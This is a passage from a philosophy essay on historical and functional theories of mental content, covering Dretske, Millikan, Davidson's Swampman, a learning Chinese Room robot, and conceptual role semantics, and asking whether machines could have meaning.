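The frog may be a harder case than a person because it can do so little with its signal. The robot raised in Beijing uses its hamburger symbol when it looks for hamburgers, carries them, takes orders and answers questions. A rubber hamburger might look like a real one on camera, but a customer who ordered a hamburger wouldn't accept it. The more uses a symbol has, the fewer things it could stand for if all of those uses are to succeed.

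### What learning adds

Dretske agreed that representation depends on functions, but in *Explaining Behavior* (1988) he argued that natural selection doesn't provide the functions that beliefs need. Some moths dive when they hear a bat. Selection explains why moths with this wiring exist today, but not why a particular moth dives. That moth dives because of the wiring its genes gave it, and it would dive at the same sound even if every bat had died the day before it hatched. Dretske wanted a belief's content to help explain what the believer does, and he thought learning makes this possible.

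On his account, this happens as follows:

1. A state inside an animal, C, indicates some condition in its surroundings, F.
2. The results of a certain movement, M, depend on whether F is present.
3. Because C indicates F, the good or bad results change the animal so that C now causes M, or prevents it.
4. C has thereby acquired the function of indicating F, and if it later occurs without F, it misrepresents.

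In one of Dretske's later examples, a bird eats a poisonous monarch butterfly and vomits. The next time it sees that pattern of orange and black, it leaves the butterfly alone. It also avoids the viceroy, a similar-looking butterfly that is good to eat. The sight of the viceroy triggers the bird's response, but Dretske distinguishes this triggering cause from the structuring cause, which is whatever made the sight have this effect. The structuring cause is the past connection between the pattern and a poisonous meal. What the internal state C indicated thus explains the bird's behaviour, even though only C's physical properties act on the bird's nerves.

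This improves on the learning period in Dretske's 1981 theory, because the bird learns by vomiting and doesn't need a teacher who already knows what HORSE should mean. But some doubt about content remains. If viceroys were common where the bird learned, the pattern indicated only that there was a monarch or a viceroy, so the bird makes no mistake when it refuses a viceroy. Dretske could say that C indicated monarchs if there were no viceroys in the area. The content of the bird's state would then depend on where the bird grew up, but anyone persuaded by Twin Earth should find that acceptable.

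The account also excludes innate beliefs. A newly hatched cuckoo rolls the other eggs out of the nest. It hasn't learned to do this, so on Dretske's view no belief explains it. He accepted this, and it seems right for a cuckoo chick. The view is harder to accept if babies are born with some expectations about objects or faces, because those wouldn't be beliefs either, however similar they were to learned beliefs.

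### Words that other people used first

A person can think about Aristotle without having met him, and neither natural selection nor trial and error explains how. In lectures given in 1970 and published as *Naming and Necessity*, the American philosopher Saul Kripke suggested that the history of the name explains it. Parents name a baby and use the name when they talk to their friends. The friends pass it on, and it eventually reaches people who never met the person but are connected to that person by the chain of speakers.

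In one of Kripke's examples, someone has heard of Richard Feynman but knows only that he was a physicist, which doesn't distinguish him from Murray Gell-Mann. The name still refers to Feynman, because the chain of speakers who passed it on leads back to him. A name also still refers to its bearer when what people believe about him is true of someone else instead. Most people who have heard of the logician Kurt Gödel know only that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. Kripke imagined that a man called Schmidt did the work and that Gödel stole the manuscript. These people would then have a false belief about Gödel, not a true one about Schmidt.

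To join the chain, Kripke held, speakers must intend to use a name for the same thing as the people they got it from. Someone who hears about Napoleon and gives the name to a pet aardvark has no such intention, so the name now refers to the aardvark. Even this intention may not be enough. Gareth Evans pointed out in 1973 that "Madagascar" once referred to part of the African mainland, and that Marco Polo applied it to the island through a misunderstanding, although he presumably meant to use it as others did.

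Burge's patient, who thinks he has arthritis in his thigh, depends on other people in a similar way. He would accept a doctor's correction, and his word means what the experts mean by it. This deference is less obviously a matter of history, because his willingness to accept correction is a present trait, but the past may still determine whose correction counts. Suppose someone secretly moves Oscar to Twin Earth overnight. When he asks for water the next morning, he is surely still asking for H2O, though everyone around him uses the word for XYZ. After many years, he probably means XYZ. Burge discussed such slow changes in 1988, and they are hard to explain by present surroundings alone.

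These chains are a problem for the history account because they pass meaning on without creating it. The parents must already be able to think about the baby, and each later speaker needs an intention, which is itself about something. A machine could join Kripke's chain only if it had such intentions, and whether it can have them is the original question. Millikan's theory requires less of the speaker, because words themselves can have proper functions. People copy a word because earlier uses of it worked, so it has a function whoever says it. But the same would be true of a word that a parrot repeats, and nobody thinks this makes the parrot understand it.

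### Why Dretske denies that adding machines add

Dretske applied his view of meaning to computers in a lecture to the American Philosophical Association, *Machines and the mental* (1985). He agreed with Searle that computers lack something essential, and he even denied that adding machines add. Adding is an operation on numbers, but the machine works on physical tokens that stand for numbers because people have decided they do. If a hotel used the same keys and display as a code for rooms, the machine would do exactly what it does now. The meanings we assign make no difference to how it works, so Dretske thinks they are irrelevant to what it is doing. In *Minds, Machines and Meaning* (1986), he similarly holds that symbols are information only if they have some relevance for whatever manipulates them.

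Dretske worried about conceding that machines can even add, because then "the barriers between mind and machine have been breached". Hauser's *Why Isn't My Pocket Calculator a Thinking Thing?* quotes this remark and notes the irony that calculation is one of the abilities traditionally thought to raise people above animals. This worry is not in itself a reason to deny that calculators add. The argument about the hotel is better, but it shows only that a calculator's symbols get their meaning from us, and one could accept that and still say that the calculator adds.

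Sensors wouldn't be enough to satisfy Dretske either. He describes a police dog that wags its tail when it smells marijuana. Some state of its brain occurs when marijuana is present and makes the tail wag, so in one sense the state means that marijuana is there. But Dretske denies that the dog believes this, because the state's meaning doesn't explain the wagging. When he smells marijuana himself and wags a finger, he says, the meaning does explain the movement. He tries to show how this is possible with the example of a doorbell. Learning that the ringing goes with a visitor at the door changes how someone responds to it, so the connection that gives the sound its meaning has changed what the sound does.

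Ansgar Beckermann (1989), in *Bedeutungsverstehen als Kennzeichen des Mentalen*, points out that dogs can learn about bells too. His dog Hasso has learned that a ringing bell means there is food in the kitchen. If Hasso is on the sofa when it rings, he runs to the kitchen. If the door is shut, he may jump out of the window and come in through the garden. If he isn't hungry, he stays where he is. His response to the bell varies with the circumstances, and the best explanation of all these responses is that he believes there is food in the kitchen.

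Beckermann also doubts that the meaning of a sign ever causes anything. Suppose Hasso's owner starts ringing the bell only when it is raining. The bell now means rain, but Hasso still runs to the kitchen. Beckermann argues that he runs because of what he takes the bell to mean. Dretske's 1988 account can answer that the bell's past connection with food shaped Hasso's response, and a change of meaning today can't alter that. But Beckermann seems right about dogs. If learning is what lets meaning explain behaviour, Dretske has no good reason to exclude an animal that learns.

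He would also have no good reason to exclude a machine that learns. Beckermann thinks a machine could understand signs if its senses normally put it in a certain state only when, say, there was food in the kitchen, and if it could learn to enter the same state when it heard a bell. He sees no obstacle in principle to building one. Dretske came close to agreeing when he told Dennett in correspondence that people could create an artefact that acquired original intentionality, but not one that had it at the moment of its creation.

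### Is a designer's purpose a history too?

Dretske's distinction between the new machine and the experienced one depends on discounting what the designers did. In *If You Can't Make One, You Don't Know How It Works*, Dretske (2000) compares the kind of theory he wants to a recipe. He says, in a passage reproduced in the course notes *Robot Intentionality III*, that a recipe for candy can't list candy as an ingredient, even if the candy is someone else's. An explanation of thought therefore can't rely on a designer's thoughts.

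The obvious objection is that a designer's intentions are part of a robot's past. It seems arbitrary to count millions of years of selection, or a few years of learning, but not the months of engineering that gave the robot its parts. On Millikan's definition, artefacts have proper functions, which can come from their makers' intentions.

Dennett supports the objection with the example of a drinks machine. It was built in the United States to accept quarters, and when a quarter goes in, it enters a state he calls Q. Panama used to have a coin, the quarter-balboa, that such machines couldn't distinguish from a quarter. If a Panamanian company chooses the machine because it detects these coins, Q comes to mean that a quarter-balboa is present, even though nothing inside the machine has changed. The machine is now in error when an American quarter puts it in Q. Most philosophers would accept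 this because the machine's states have only the meaning that people give them, but Dennett thinks the same is true of us.

Dennett imagines that you want to see the twenty-fifth century and have yourself put into hibernation inside a robot that must keep you safe until 2401. You can't supervise the robot, so you design it to find energy, recognise danger, make plans and learn from its errors. Dennett argues that if the robot's states have only derived intentionality because you built it for your own purposes, then our states do too, because on one view of evolution our bodies are machines for preserving our genes.

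Unlike human designers, as Dennett himself mentions, genes don't represent anything and natural selection has no foresight. If our thoughts get their content from selection, they don't get it from anybody else's thoughts, so this explanation doesn't break Dretske's rule that an account of thought can't presuppose thought. The rule does prevent us from explaining all meaning by designers, but a state with a designed function could still have meaning for the machine. Children's thoughts are their own even though their parents deliberately teach them what words mean.

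Millikan's question about who uses a signal separates the machines better. The people who read a calculator's display are its consumers, and the calculator does nothing with the answer. In a robot, the state that indicates a hamburger guides the robot's own arm. An engineer may have given both states their functions, but only the robot's state has the function of guiding the machine it belongs to. Dretske would still call its intentionality derived until the robot had learned something, but the robot's own use of the state matters more to someone who follows Millikan.

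### The room with a past

The man in the Chinese Room works from a book written by people who knew about restaurants from experience, but the room has had no such experience. *The Chinese Room Argument and Replies to it* suggests that a critic of Searle could object that the man has no capacity to learn from the program. If the book never changes, a bad answer has no effect on the next one. A customer could complain every day that the wrong dish had arrived, and the man would copy out the same apology each time. So on Dretske's account, none of the room's symbols has acquired a function through learning. On Millikan's account, the symbols may have functions that come from the programmers, but only the people outside use the answers to find out about hamburgers.

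Searle can change this part of the story, because a program can include rules for altering its own rules. Suppose the man sits inside the robot in Beijing from its first day and keeps a ledger. The number in row 40 determines how readily one string of characters from the camera leads to another string for the arm. When a third string comes in, he adds one to the number, and when a fourth comes in, he subtracts one. The third string occurs when a customer accepts what the robot has brought, and the fourth when a customer sends it back. After several years the number is 900, and the robot reliably brings hamburgers to people who order them. The man has carried out every step of the learning by hand, but he still doesn't know what any of the characters mean.

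So Searle can repeat his answer to the robot reply for a system that has learned, but the answer is no more effective than it was the first time. The history account explains why the man learns nothing about hamburgers. Row 40 contains 900 because hamburgers pleased the customers who had ordered them, but the man wrote 900 because his instructions told him to. Hamburgers have shaped the ledger, and through it the robot's behaviour, but not the man's beliefs about what the characters stand for. Although he was there for all those years, he lacks the right kind of history, in which the things the characters stand for shape how he himself uses them.

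The case is harder if the man memorises the ledger. The number 900 is then stored in his brain, so hamburgers have shaped one of his own states, and he still understands no Chinese. But the man uses that state to remember what row 40 says, while the robot uses it to decide what to carry to a table. A defender of the history account can say that the state means a number to the man and something about hamburgers to the robot. Searle would reply that there is only one thinker here, which returns the argument to the dispute over the systems reply.

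Searle has a deeper objection that doesn't depend on the Chinese room. In *The Construction of Social Reality* (1995), he argues that nature contains causes but no functions apart from those that observers assign. On his view, we say that the heart is for pumping blood because we value survival. If he is right, neither selection nor learning can give a state the function of indicating something. Millikan can answer that her definition mentions only what earlier hearts did and why later ones exist, and that these facts don't depend on an observer. Searle could accept these facts and still deny that they make any signal correct or mistaken. Keeping the man in the robot for more years wouldn't settle this disagreement.

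People who accept the history account disagree about what happens if someone copies the finished ledger and gives it to another man in a new robot. On Millikan's definition, a copy can inherit a function if it exists because the original performed that function successfully, so the new robot's hamburger symbol could mean hamburger from its first day at work. On Dretske's account, the new robot hasn't learned anything yet, and the ledger only lets it benefit from what another robot learned.

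## Would an exact copy without a past have a mind?

Hamburgers shaped the hamburger symbol in the robot with the copied ledger, though only by way of another robot. In *Knowing One's Own Mind* (1987), the American philosopher Donald Davidson (1917–2003) imagines a copy without even this connection to the past. He is standing in a swamp when lightning strikes a dead tree. His body breaks down into its elements, and by pure coincidence the tree turns into his exact physical replica, made of different molecules. The replica, Swampman, leaves the swamp, and nobody can tell it from the original. It greets Davidson's friends in English, moves into his house and seems to write philosophical articles.

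Davidson says that he and Swampman, his exact copy, differ. Swampman can't recognise Davidson's friends, because he has never met them, and he can't remember Davidson's house. He doesn't mean house when he makes the sound "house", because he didn't learn it in a situation that would give it any meaning. Davidson doesn't see how Swampman could mean anything by his sounds or have any thoughts.

The claim about memory is easy to accept, since nobody can remember a house they have never seen, just as nobody can be divorced without having married. The conclusion about thoughts in general goes much further. Swampman is standing in water, and it isn't obvious that he needs a past to think the water is wet. Even David Papineau, who defends a historical theory of thought, admits that it seems odd to deny that Swampman could think this.

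Davidson's case for the importance of the past doesn't rest on Swampman or, he says, on any other thought experiment. If only seeing the moon makes someone accept a certain sentence, the sentence probably means something like "There's the moon". A person can learn the word "moon" without seeing the moon, but Davidson thinks all language must rest on some direct connections of this kind, formed in the past, because otherwise nobody could find out what anyone else thinks. But an interpreter would find that seeing the moon makes Swampman say "There's the moon" on his first night. His response is as useful to the interpreter as Davidson's would have been, although Swampman never learned it.

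### The objection from Swampman

Critics of historical theories turned the story into an argument against them:

1. If thought requires a certain past, Swampman has no thoughts.
2. Swampman has thoughts.
3. So thought does not require a certain past.

The evidence for the second premise is the same as our evidence that other people think. Swampman answers questions, changes his plans when it rains and can explain why he did so. Fodor sided with the critics in *The Elm and the Expert*. By then his theory took no account of a thinker's past, so it has no difficulty with the case. Louise Antony also sided with them in her 1996 article *Equal Rights for Swamp-persons*.

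David Braddon-Mitchell and Frank Jackson added a medical example in 1997. Surgeons give silicon implants to patients whose damaged brains can no longer form certain beliefs. It would be absurd for a patient whose beliefs had returned to complain that the implant had no history of natural selection. Since the implant might get a function from its designers, Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson then suppose that a perfect replica forms by chance in the laboratory overnight and that the surgeon uses it by accident. The patient still seems to have no reason to complain.

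### Accepting that the copy has no thoughts

Dretske and Millikan reject the second premise. In 1996 Dretske compared Swampman with a molecular duplicate of his own Toyota that a whirlwind happens to assemble. If the needle on its dashboard didn't move when someone filled the tank, we would want to say that the fuel gauge was broken, even though nobody made the needle to measure fuel and so it wouldn't have failed at anything. This shows how readily we see a purpose in something that looks familiar. But if the needle did move with the fuel, a driver could rely on it, and a critic can say that this is all we need from a gauge.

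Dretske came to apply the same view to the whole mind. According to Skokowski's *Review of Naturalizing the Mind*, Dretske held that all mental facts are facts about informational functions. On that view, Swampman would lack experiences as well as beliefs.

Millikan described a chance double of this kind in 1984, three years before Davidson, and denied that it would have any beliefs or hopes. In *On Swampkinds*, written for a 1996 journal symposium on Swampman, she explains that Davidson was concerned with the copy's lack of a personal past, while she was more concerned with its lack of an evolutionary one.

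She first asks whether the dispute is only about words. William James told of campers who walked around a tree while a squirrel on the trunk kept turning to face them. Whether they went around the squirrel depends only on what "around" means. A man's thoughts about his wife normally have an evolutionary past, a personal past, the right wiring in his brain and present connections with her. If one of these is missing, perhaps we can simply decide whether to keep calling them thoughts. A forum post, *Teleosemantics & Swampman*, treats the question as a choice between two definitions of meaning, one based on the past and one on present structure.

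Millikan thinks there is more to it, because we classify things in order to learn about them. She calls a group a real kind if its members are alike for a reason, so that studying some of them tells us about the rest. A student can learn about frogs by dissecting one, because frogs inherit their genes from other frogs and selection removes most harmful changes. Davidson is like other people for a similar reason. Swampman is like Davidson because their bodies have the same structure, but no single reason explains why Swampman is like the rest of us. She concludes that human psychology doesn't cover him. She also holds that his organs have no functions, remarking that if his brain makes good cannibal soup, "that is as much its function as thinking." She argues that if there is no right way for his brain to work, he thinks neither truly nor falsely, and so doesn't think at all.

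But a doctor who set Swampman's broken leg would be wise to use what medicine has learned from human legs. Millikan can explain why this works, since Swampman is like Davidson and Davidson is like other people. The same reasoning lets us apply human psychology to Swampman, and it would predict his behavior as well as Davidson's. Millikan denies that Swampman thinks because she also claims that an activity with no purpose isn't thinking, and her critics reject that claim.

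Millikan's argument about reference is harder to answer. Suppose Swampman sees the sister of Davidson's wife in the garden and takes her for the wife. To call this a mistake without mentioning the past, we have to consider how he would respond in other circumstances, and Millikan asks which ones count. If the wife wore a perfect disguise, he wouldn't recognise her. If a woman in Australia who looks just like her moved to Berkeley, he would greet that woman as his wife. It is also unclear whether he may use glasses or a telescope. We can't say that the conditions must be normal, because he belongs to no species and has never been in any conditions before.

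Fodor tries to meet this challenge by appealing to which connections depend on which, without relying on normal conditions. If his theory fails, for instance because it implies that HORSE means a pattern on the retina, Millikan has a good reason to appeal to history. But the dispute about what the frog's signal means suggests that history may not fully determine meaning either.

### Is a chance copy of a cow a cow?

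Karen Neander's contribution to the 1996 symposium was about a chance copy of a cow. Biologists define species by descent, so the copy is not a cow, even if it looks exactly like one. As Millikan reports, Neander objected that philosophers have no business changing this definition. If the science of the mind classifies beliefs by their history too, Swampman's states are not beliefs, even if they seem to be. In *What really lives in the swamp*, Richmond writes that many philosophers consider this kind of reply conclusive.

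The swamp cow shows that something can look and behave exactly like a member of a kind without belonging to it. It doesn't show that having beliefs depends on history in the way that being a cow does. The copy may not be a cow, but it walks, chews grass and gives milk, because those activities don't depend on its ancestry. Neander still needs a reason to think that believing is more like being a cow than like chewing grass. Millikan, who agrees with her about Swampman, also asks what difference it would make to follow the biologists' usage.

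### Does an imaginary case matter?

Papineau used to say that a good theory could overrule our intuitions about Swampman. In *The Status of Teleosemantics, or How to Stop Worrying About Swampman* (2001), he describes changing his mind when a graduate student, Eilert Sundt-Ohlsen, asked whether it would be all right to kill and eat swamp people. Papineau first thought that it might be wrong because swamp people could be conscious. But most people think it acceptable to kill cows painlessly, although cows are probably conscious too. Killing people is different because they make plans and form relationships, which swamp people could not do on Papineau's theory. Yet he agreed that eating swamp people would clearly be wrong.

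Papineau now replies that Swampman is irrelevant because he is imaginary. We ordinarily recognise beliefs by their role in guiding what people do. Papineau takes teleosemantics, the family of theories that explain content by functions acquired through selection or learning, to be a claim about which states actually fill that role. He compares it with the claim that water is H2O. An imaginary Twin Earth where a different substance, XYZ, does everything that water does here doesn't refute that claim, even though someone dying of thirst there would gladly drink XYZ. Similarly, the patient with the chance-made implant cares about what the implant does, whatever states actually fill the role of beliefs in people.

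This protects Papineau's theory from Swampman, but it gives up part of the history account. He allows that swamp people might have beliefs, if "belief" can apply to whatever fills the role of belief in the imagined situation. All actual thinkers would then have the right kind of past, but a thinker could exist without one. On the history account, at least in the version that conflicts with Strong AI, nothing could have a mind without such a past.

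Papineau also accepts that actual cases would threaten his account. If there were plenty of swamp people, he says, the role of belief would not pick out states with a history of selection. Peters (2014), in *Teleosemantics, Swampman, and Strong Representationalism*, tries to exploit this with a version of the argument that doesn't rely on fictitious creatures. A machine might also be an actual case if its states did everything beliefs do but had no functions from selection, learning or design.

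In 2020, Peter Schulte objected to the comparison with water. Being made of H2O explains why water behaves as it does. Water also covers 71 per cent of the Earth, but that isn't what makes it water, because it doesn't explain how water behaves. Schulte thinks a history of selection doesn't explain how a belief works now either.

Papineau answered in 2022 that history explains why the same group of features occurs together in so many animals. Eyes have evolved separately dozens of times because selection favoured animals that could fit their behaviour to their surroundings. This time he concluded that Swampman definitely wouldn't represent anything. But history can explain why a feature is common without being part of what the feature is. Selection explains why sharks and dolphins are both streamlined, but being streamlined is only a matter of shape, so a chance copy of a dolphin would be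 streamlined too.

### How soon would the copy start to think?

In a footnote, Davidson allows that something made by accident could eventually think. Swampman, he writes, "simply needs time" to acquire a history. Davidson doesn't say how much time, and it might differ from word to word. Swampman's word "moon" might start to mean the moon after he had seen it on a few evenings, but "molybdenum" might not mean molybdenum until he had talked to a chemist.

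On Dretske's account, Swampman has to learn before he can have beliefs, which may be difficult because he already does most things correctly. Dretske's bird learned to avoid monarch butterflies by eating one and vomiting. A chance copy of that bird would avoid monarchs from the start, so it would never eat one, get sick and learn from it. Dretske could say that success also counts as learning when it preserves a connection in the brain that would otherwise have faded. Swampman would then acquire beliefs one at a time over his first weeks, but neither he nor anyone else would notice any change.

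Millikan's theory seems to rule out even this gradual change. She holds that reference needs an evolutionary past as well as a personal one, because the evolutionary past determines how a person's experiences give their thoughts an object. Suppose lightning produces a copy of a newborn girl, and a family brings up the copy. Twenty years later, the copy has gone to school, made friends and had her mistakes corrected. Davidson and Dretske could count her as a thinker, but on Millikan's theory she apparently has no thoughts. This is much harder to believe than that Swampman has none in his first minute.

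A defender of selection can avoid this result by treating learning as another kind of selection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* describes Papineau's view that a desire can get its content from effects that were rewarding in the person's own past. The woman has had twenty years of rewards. If she had a child, Millikan's definition might give the child's heart a function that her own heart lacks, since the child would exist partly because her heart had pumped.

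### Can the past explain what happens now?

Historical theories have a problem with causation, whatever our intuitions about Swampman. The robot from Beijing and its chance duplicate reach for a hamburger in the same way, although on the history account only the original robot's symbol means hamburger. So the meaning seems to make no difference to what either machine does. Yet we normally think people reach for a hamburger partly because they believe it is one.

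Davidson answers the related worry that historical theories must place thoughts outside the head. Sunburn is a condition of the skin, but it is sunburn only if the sun caused it, and someone else's skin could be in exactly the same condition for another reason. Similarly, a thought can be a state of the brain even though its past helps make it the thought it is. But sunburned skin peels because of the damage, and it would peel just the same if a lamp had caused that damage.

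Dretske addresses the problem of causation by distinguishing triggering causes from structuring causes, a distinction he applied to the bird that avoids the viceroy. In his *Psychological vs. biological explanations of behavior*, he illustrates it with a computer mouse. Moving the mouse triggers the movement of the cursor, but the computer's hardware and programming are the structuring causes, because they explain why moving the mouse has that effect.

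Dretske holds that behaviour is the whole process in which an internal state causes a movement, so explaining behaviour means explaining why that state causes that movement. In both machines, a signal from the camera triggers the reach. The signal has this effect in the robot because of years of success with hamburgers, but in the duplicate it does so by chance. The robot's past can therefore help to explain what it does, even though the duplicate makes the same movement.

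In *Dretske on Explaining Behavior*, Ludwig (1993) doubts that this is the kind of explanation we want. He says we would still explain someone's actions by their reasons even if we were convinced that they had existed for exactly five minutes. He also points out that a belief doesn't lead to one fixed movement. If I believe you have insulted me, I might do nothing, hit you or start plotting your downfall, depending on what else I believe and want. Learning could explain why an internal state came to cause one of these responses, but people also act on their beliefs in ways they never have before.

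Ludwig's main objection is that content arrives too late to explain why the state causes the movement. On Dretske's account, a state gets its content only by coming to control a movement, so by the time the robot's state means hamburger, it already makes the arm reach. The state makes the arm reach because it used to indicate hamburgers, not because it now represents them. Dretske could reply that when we mention the content, we are pointing to what the state used to indicate, but Ludwig asks why we wouldn't then just mention what it used to indicate.

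According to *Can mental representations be triggering causes?* (2003), other critics complained that Dretske explains only why one type of state causes one type of movement. They wanted to know how a state's content matters each time it produces a movement.

Dretske's distinction shows that a system's past can explain why it responds as it does, but not that meaning makes a difference to what happens now. No historical theory can show this as long as an exact duplicate without meaning would do the same things. Papineau accepts that a history of selection is not the kind of property that causes anything. He thinks it is still useful to know about, and compares it with knowing that a spinning wheel was originally a bicycle. Someone who already knew everything about how the wheel works would learn nothing more from this about what it will do, but someone who knew less could use it to understand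 the wheel's quirks. This is a good reason to study the history of our minds, but it doesn't show that a mind must have a history.

The problem also affects the reply to Searle's charge that the robot is a dummy. That reply was that we need to know the robot's beliefs to predict what it will do. We can predict what the duplicate will do in the same way and just as well. A defender of the history account who thinks this shows that the robot has beliefs should think the same about the duplicate.

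### Four robots with the same memory

Tossing a coin could produce an exact copy of a robot's memory file, because the file is only a string of ones and zeros. The chance of getting a particular file of just 1,000 bits is 1 in 2^1000, or about 1 in 10^301, so nobody will ever see it happen, but no law of nature forbids it. This example avoids an objection to the swamp case. Millikan mentions biologists who object that molecules as large as haemoglobin can't form by chance collisions, because the parts wouldn't stick together.

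Suppose four robots run the Chinese program C and have identical memories. One learned about hamburgers in Beijing. Engineers copied its memory file into a second robot, and a third received an identical file produced by coin tosses. The fourth also learned in Beijing, but someone has just disconnected its sensors. The table shows whether each robot's hamburger symbol means hamburger at that moment, according to each theory. "Stated" means that the philosopher has given this verdict on similar cases, since none of them discussed these robots.

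| Robot | Strong AI | Fodor | Dretske | Millikan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned in Beijing | Yes (by definition) | Yes (inferred) | Yes (stated) | Yes (inferred) |
| Received a copy of the file | Yes (by definition) | Yes (inferred) | Not yet (inferred) | Yes (inferred) |
| Received the chance-made file | Yes (by definition) | Yes (stated) | No (stated) | No (stated) |
| Learned, then lost its sensors | Yes (by definition) | Unclear (inferred) | Yes (inferred) | Yes (inferred) |

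Millikan's verdict on the robot that learned depends on extending her theory from animals to machines. In *A Bet With Peacocke*, Millikan says that something new in a single individual can get its function from evolutionary history. A robot has no such history, so its new symbols would have to get their functions from the purposes of the people who designed its learning program. The copied file could then inherit those functions, as the copied ledger could.

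Dretske's verdict on the copied file is less secure. The verdict follows from his view that a new artefact can't yet have original intentionality, but his distinction between triggering and structuring causes suggests otherwise. The new robot reaches for hamburgers because a state in the first robot indicated hamburgers and reaching for them worked. If customers had sent the hamburgers back, the file would have been different and the new robot would behave differently. So hamburgers are among the structuring causes of what the new robot does. Dretske could reply that the learning must happen in the same body, but it is hard to see why a change of body should matter if the connection with hamburgers is intact.

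The robot without sensors is a problem for Fodor and for the interaction account. Hamburgers no longer cause its hamburger symbol to occur. Fodor could say that the law connecting them still holds, because it only covers cases where other things are equal, and with a broken sensor they aren't. But then the law would seem to hold for the computer drifting in deep space too, which has never had a camera. If Fodor instead says that the law no longer holds, the robot's symbol loses its meaning as soon as someone disconnects the sensors.

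That would be very hard to believe, because a person lying in a dark, silent room can still think about yesterday's lunch. So the interaction account can't require contact at every moment. If it requires only that the machine could respond to hamburgers once it had a camera, the drifting computer qualifies too. The obvious way to include the disconnected robot and exclude the drifting computer is to count the robot's earlier contact with hamburgers. This is a better argument for a history condition than anything in the debate about Swampman. But it supports only a requirement of past contact, which a robot could meet without the learning Dretske requires or the kind of function Millikan requires.

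## Are the extra conditions unnecessary, or still not enough?

Past contact may explain why the robot with disconnected sensors still has a symbol for hamburgers. But the robot also has to do something with the symbol, such as work out that a shop selling hamburgers sells food. Some philosophers think this inner activity gives symbols all the meaning they need, which would make contact and history unnecessary. Other critics think a robot could meet both conditions but feel nothing, and so still lack a mind.

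### Meaning as a place in a network

Conceptual role semantics is the view that a symbol gets its meaning from the part it plays in thinking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a symbol that means kiwi because it is connected to the symbols for "bird" and "flightless", and perhaps to stored images of typical kiwis. The symbol for "flightless" might itself be a negation attached to a symbol for flying, and the whole network would be a kind of mental dictionary. An externalist says instead that the symbol means kiwi because it is connected to actual kiwis.

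The network processes its symbols, unlike a printed dictionary. Block's *Advertisement for a Semantics for Psychology* (1986) describes a system that has stored the string FELIX IS A CAT → FELIX IS AN ANIMAL. The system tends to add FELIX IS AN ANIMAL when FELIX IS A CAT turns up, and to add FELIX IS NOT A CAT when FELIX IS NOT AN ANIMAL turns up. If the question is whether Felix is an animal, it starts looking for FELIX IS A CAT. It is hard to see what more the arrow would need in order to mean "if … then", and the system can do all of this without any contact with cats.

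Scientific terms also give the view some support. Block (1997), in *Semantics, Conceptual Role*, points out that nobody learns "force", "mass" and "momentum" from definitions in other terms, because none exist. Students learn these terms together, by using them to solve problems.

The view has more trouble explaining how a symbol can be about kiwis. Fodor imagined someone claiming that the meaning of "Did Napoleon win at Waterloo?" is an instruction to look for a certain sentence in a book in the New York Public Library. He objected that the question would then not be about Napoleon. Dretske compared the theory to trying to make ice cream without cream, which won't work however fast we turn the crank. The missing cream is the relation between symbols and the outside situations they represent. Adding more connections between symbols doesn't supply that relation, because the computer drifting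 in deep space has the same network as the robot in Beijing, but no kiwi has ever affected the computer.

It is also unclear which connections count. Suppose you infer "dangerous" from "tiger" and I don't. If every inference matters, we mean different things by "tiger", and hardly any two people mean the same thing by a word. Block notes that if only inferences like the one from "tiger" to "animal" matter, "cat" and "dog" will have the same meaning. He suggests that a science of the mind should speak of degrees of similarity in meaning rather than sameness. An externalist can distinguish "cat" from "dog" more easily, since cats cause one symbol and dogs cause the other.

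### Can understanding be syntactic?

The computer scientist William Rapaport rejects Searle's premise that syntax never suffices for semantics. In *Syntactic semantics* (1988), he argues that the kind of semantics we need to understand a language is itself symbol manipulation. He reasons that we compare the word "water" only with our concept or perception of water, which is also inside us, and never with water itself. Understanding the word therefore means linking one internal item to another, and a program can do that by responding to the form of both.

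Rapaport's favourite example is Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind from early childhood. Her teacher held one of her hands under a water pump and spelled "water" into the other, and Keller realised that the pattern of touch in one hand named what she felt in the other. One of Rapaport's essays opens with a colleague's remark that a computer could come to understand language "the same way Helen Keller did."

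Rapaport also imagined a Korean Shakespeare scholar who knows no English. The scholar reads the plays in translation and writes articles in Korean, which other people translate for admiring readers abroad. He still understands Shakespeare, and Rapaport thinks the Chinese Room might likewise contain some real understanding. Jahren (1990), in *Can semantics be syntactic?*, adapts Searle's thought experiment to Rapaport's specifications and concludes that Rapaport's arguments only seem convincing because they assume the foundations of Strong AI. The scholar is a poor model for an isolated program because he has loved people and lost them, and that experience helps him understand *King Lear* in any language.

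An externalist can accept Rapaport's description of Keller at the pump and still reject his conclusion, because what a thought is about is a separate matter from what the thinker can check from the inside. Keller linked two perceptions and couldn't compare either with the water itself, but one of them occurred because water was running over her hand. If static had produced both, she could still have linked them, but neither would have had anything to do with water.

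None of this counts against Rapaport's hopes for computers. In *Will AI Succeed?* (2022), Rapaport claims only that there is no known logical or mathematical reason to think that artificial intelligence won't match ours. The interaction account doesn't supply one, since a computer can interact with the world through a camera.

### One factor inside the head and one outside

Block's 1986 theory gives meaning two parts, and he uses a thought experiment to show why both are needed. He imagines that his trousers are on fire and that he jumps into a swimming pool because he believes water puts out fires. His counterpart on Twin Earth jumps into a pool of XYZ. Block agrees with Putnam that the two are thinking about different liquids. But they seem to jump for the same reason, and he thinks their thoughts must share something that explains this.

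They share the conceptual role of their symbols, which for Block includes nothing outside the body. The other factor in meaning is reference, which depends on the outside world. A difference in role can matter even when reference stays the same. If Block believes "I am in danger of being run over", he will jump aside. But if he thinks he is Napoleon and believes "Ned Block is in danger of being run over", he may stay where he is, although both sentences are about the same man.

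The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Narrow Mental Content* (2002) defines narrow content as content that does not depend on an individual's environment, and adds that philosophers dispute whether there is any. For Block, conceptual role provides it. Narrow content doesn't pick out a liquid by itself, but it determines which liquid the thought would be about in each place:

narrow content of "water" + Earth → H2O

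narrow content of "water" + Twin Earth → XYZ

The drifting computer goes through the same computational states as a robot in a snack bar, so its states have the same narrow content as the robot's. If narrow content is enough for thinking, the computer thinks, plans and draws conclusions just as the robot does, and the only difference is that there is nothing around it for its thoughts to be about.

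Fodor accused Block of a "fallacy of subtraction", the assumption that if we take away meaning's relation to the world, what remains is still a kind of meaning. If we take colour away from redness, we don't get colourless redness. Block answers that he only needs conceptual role to be part of meaning, or to help determine it, and that whether to call it "content" is a question about words. This is a good defence of his theory, but it weakens the case for the drifting computer. In his 1997 article, Block says that wide content involves truth or falsity but narrow content doesn't. The computer's "belief" that there is a hamburger on the counter would then be neither true nor false, and it is odd to call something a belief if nothing could make it true.

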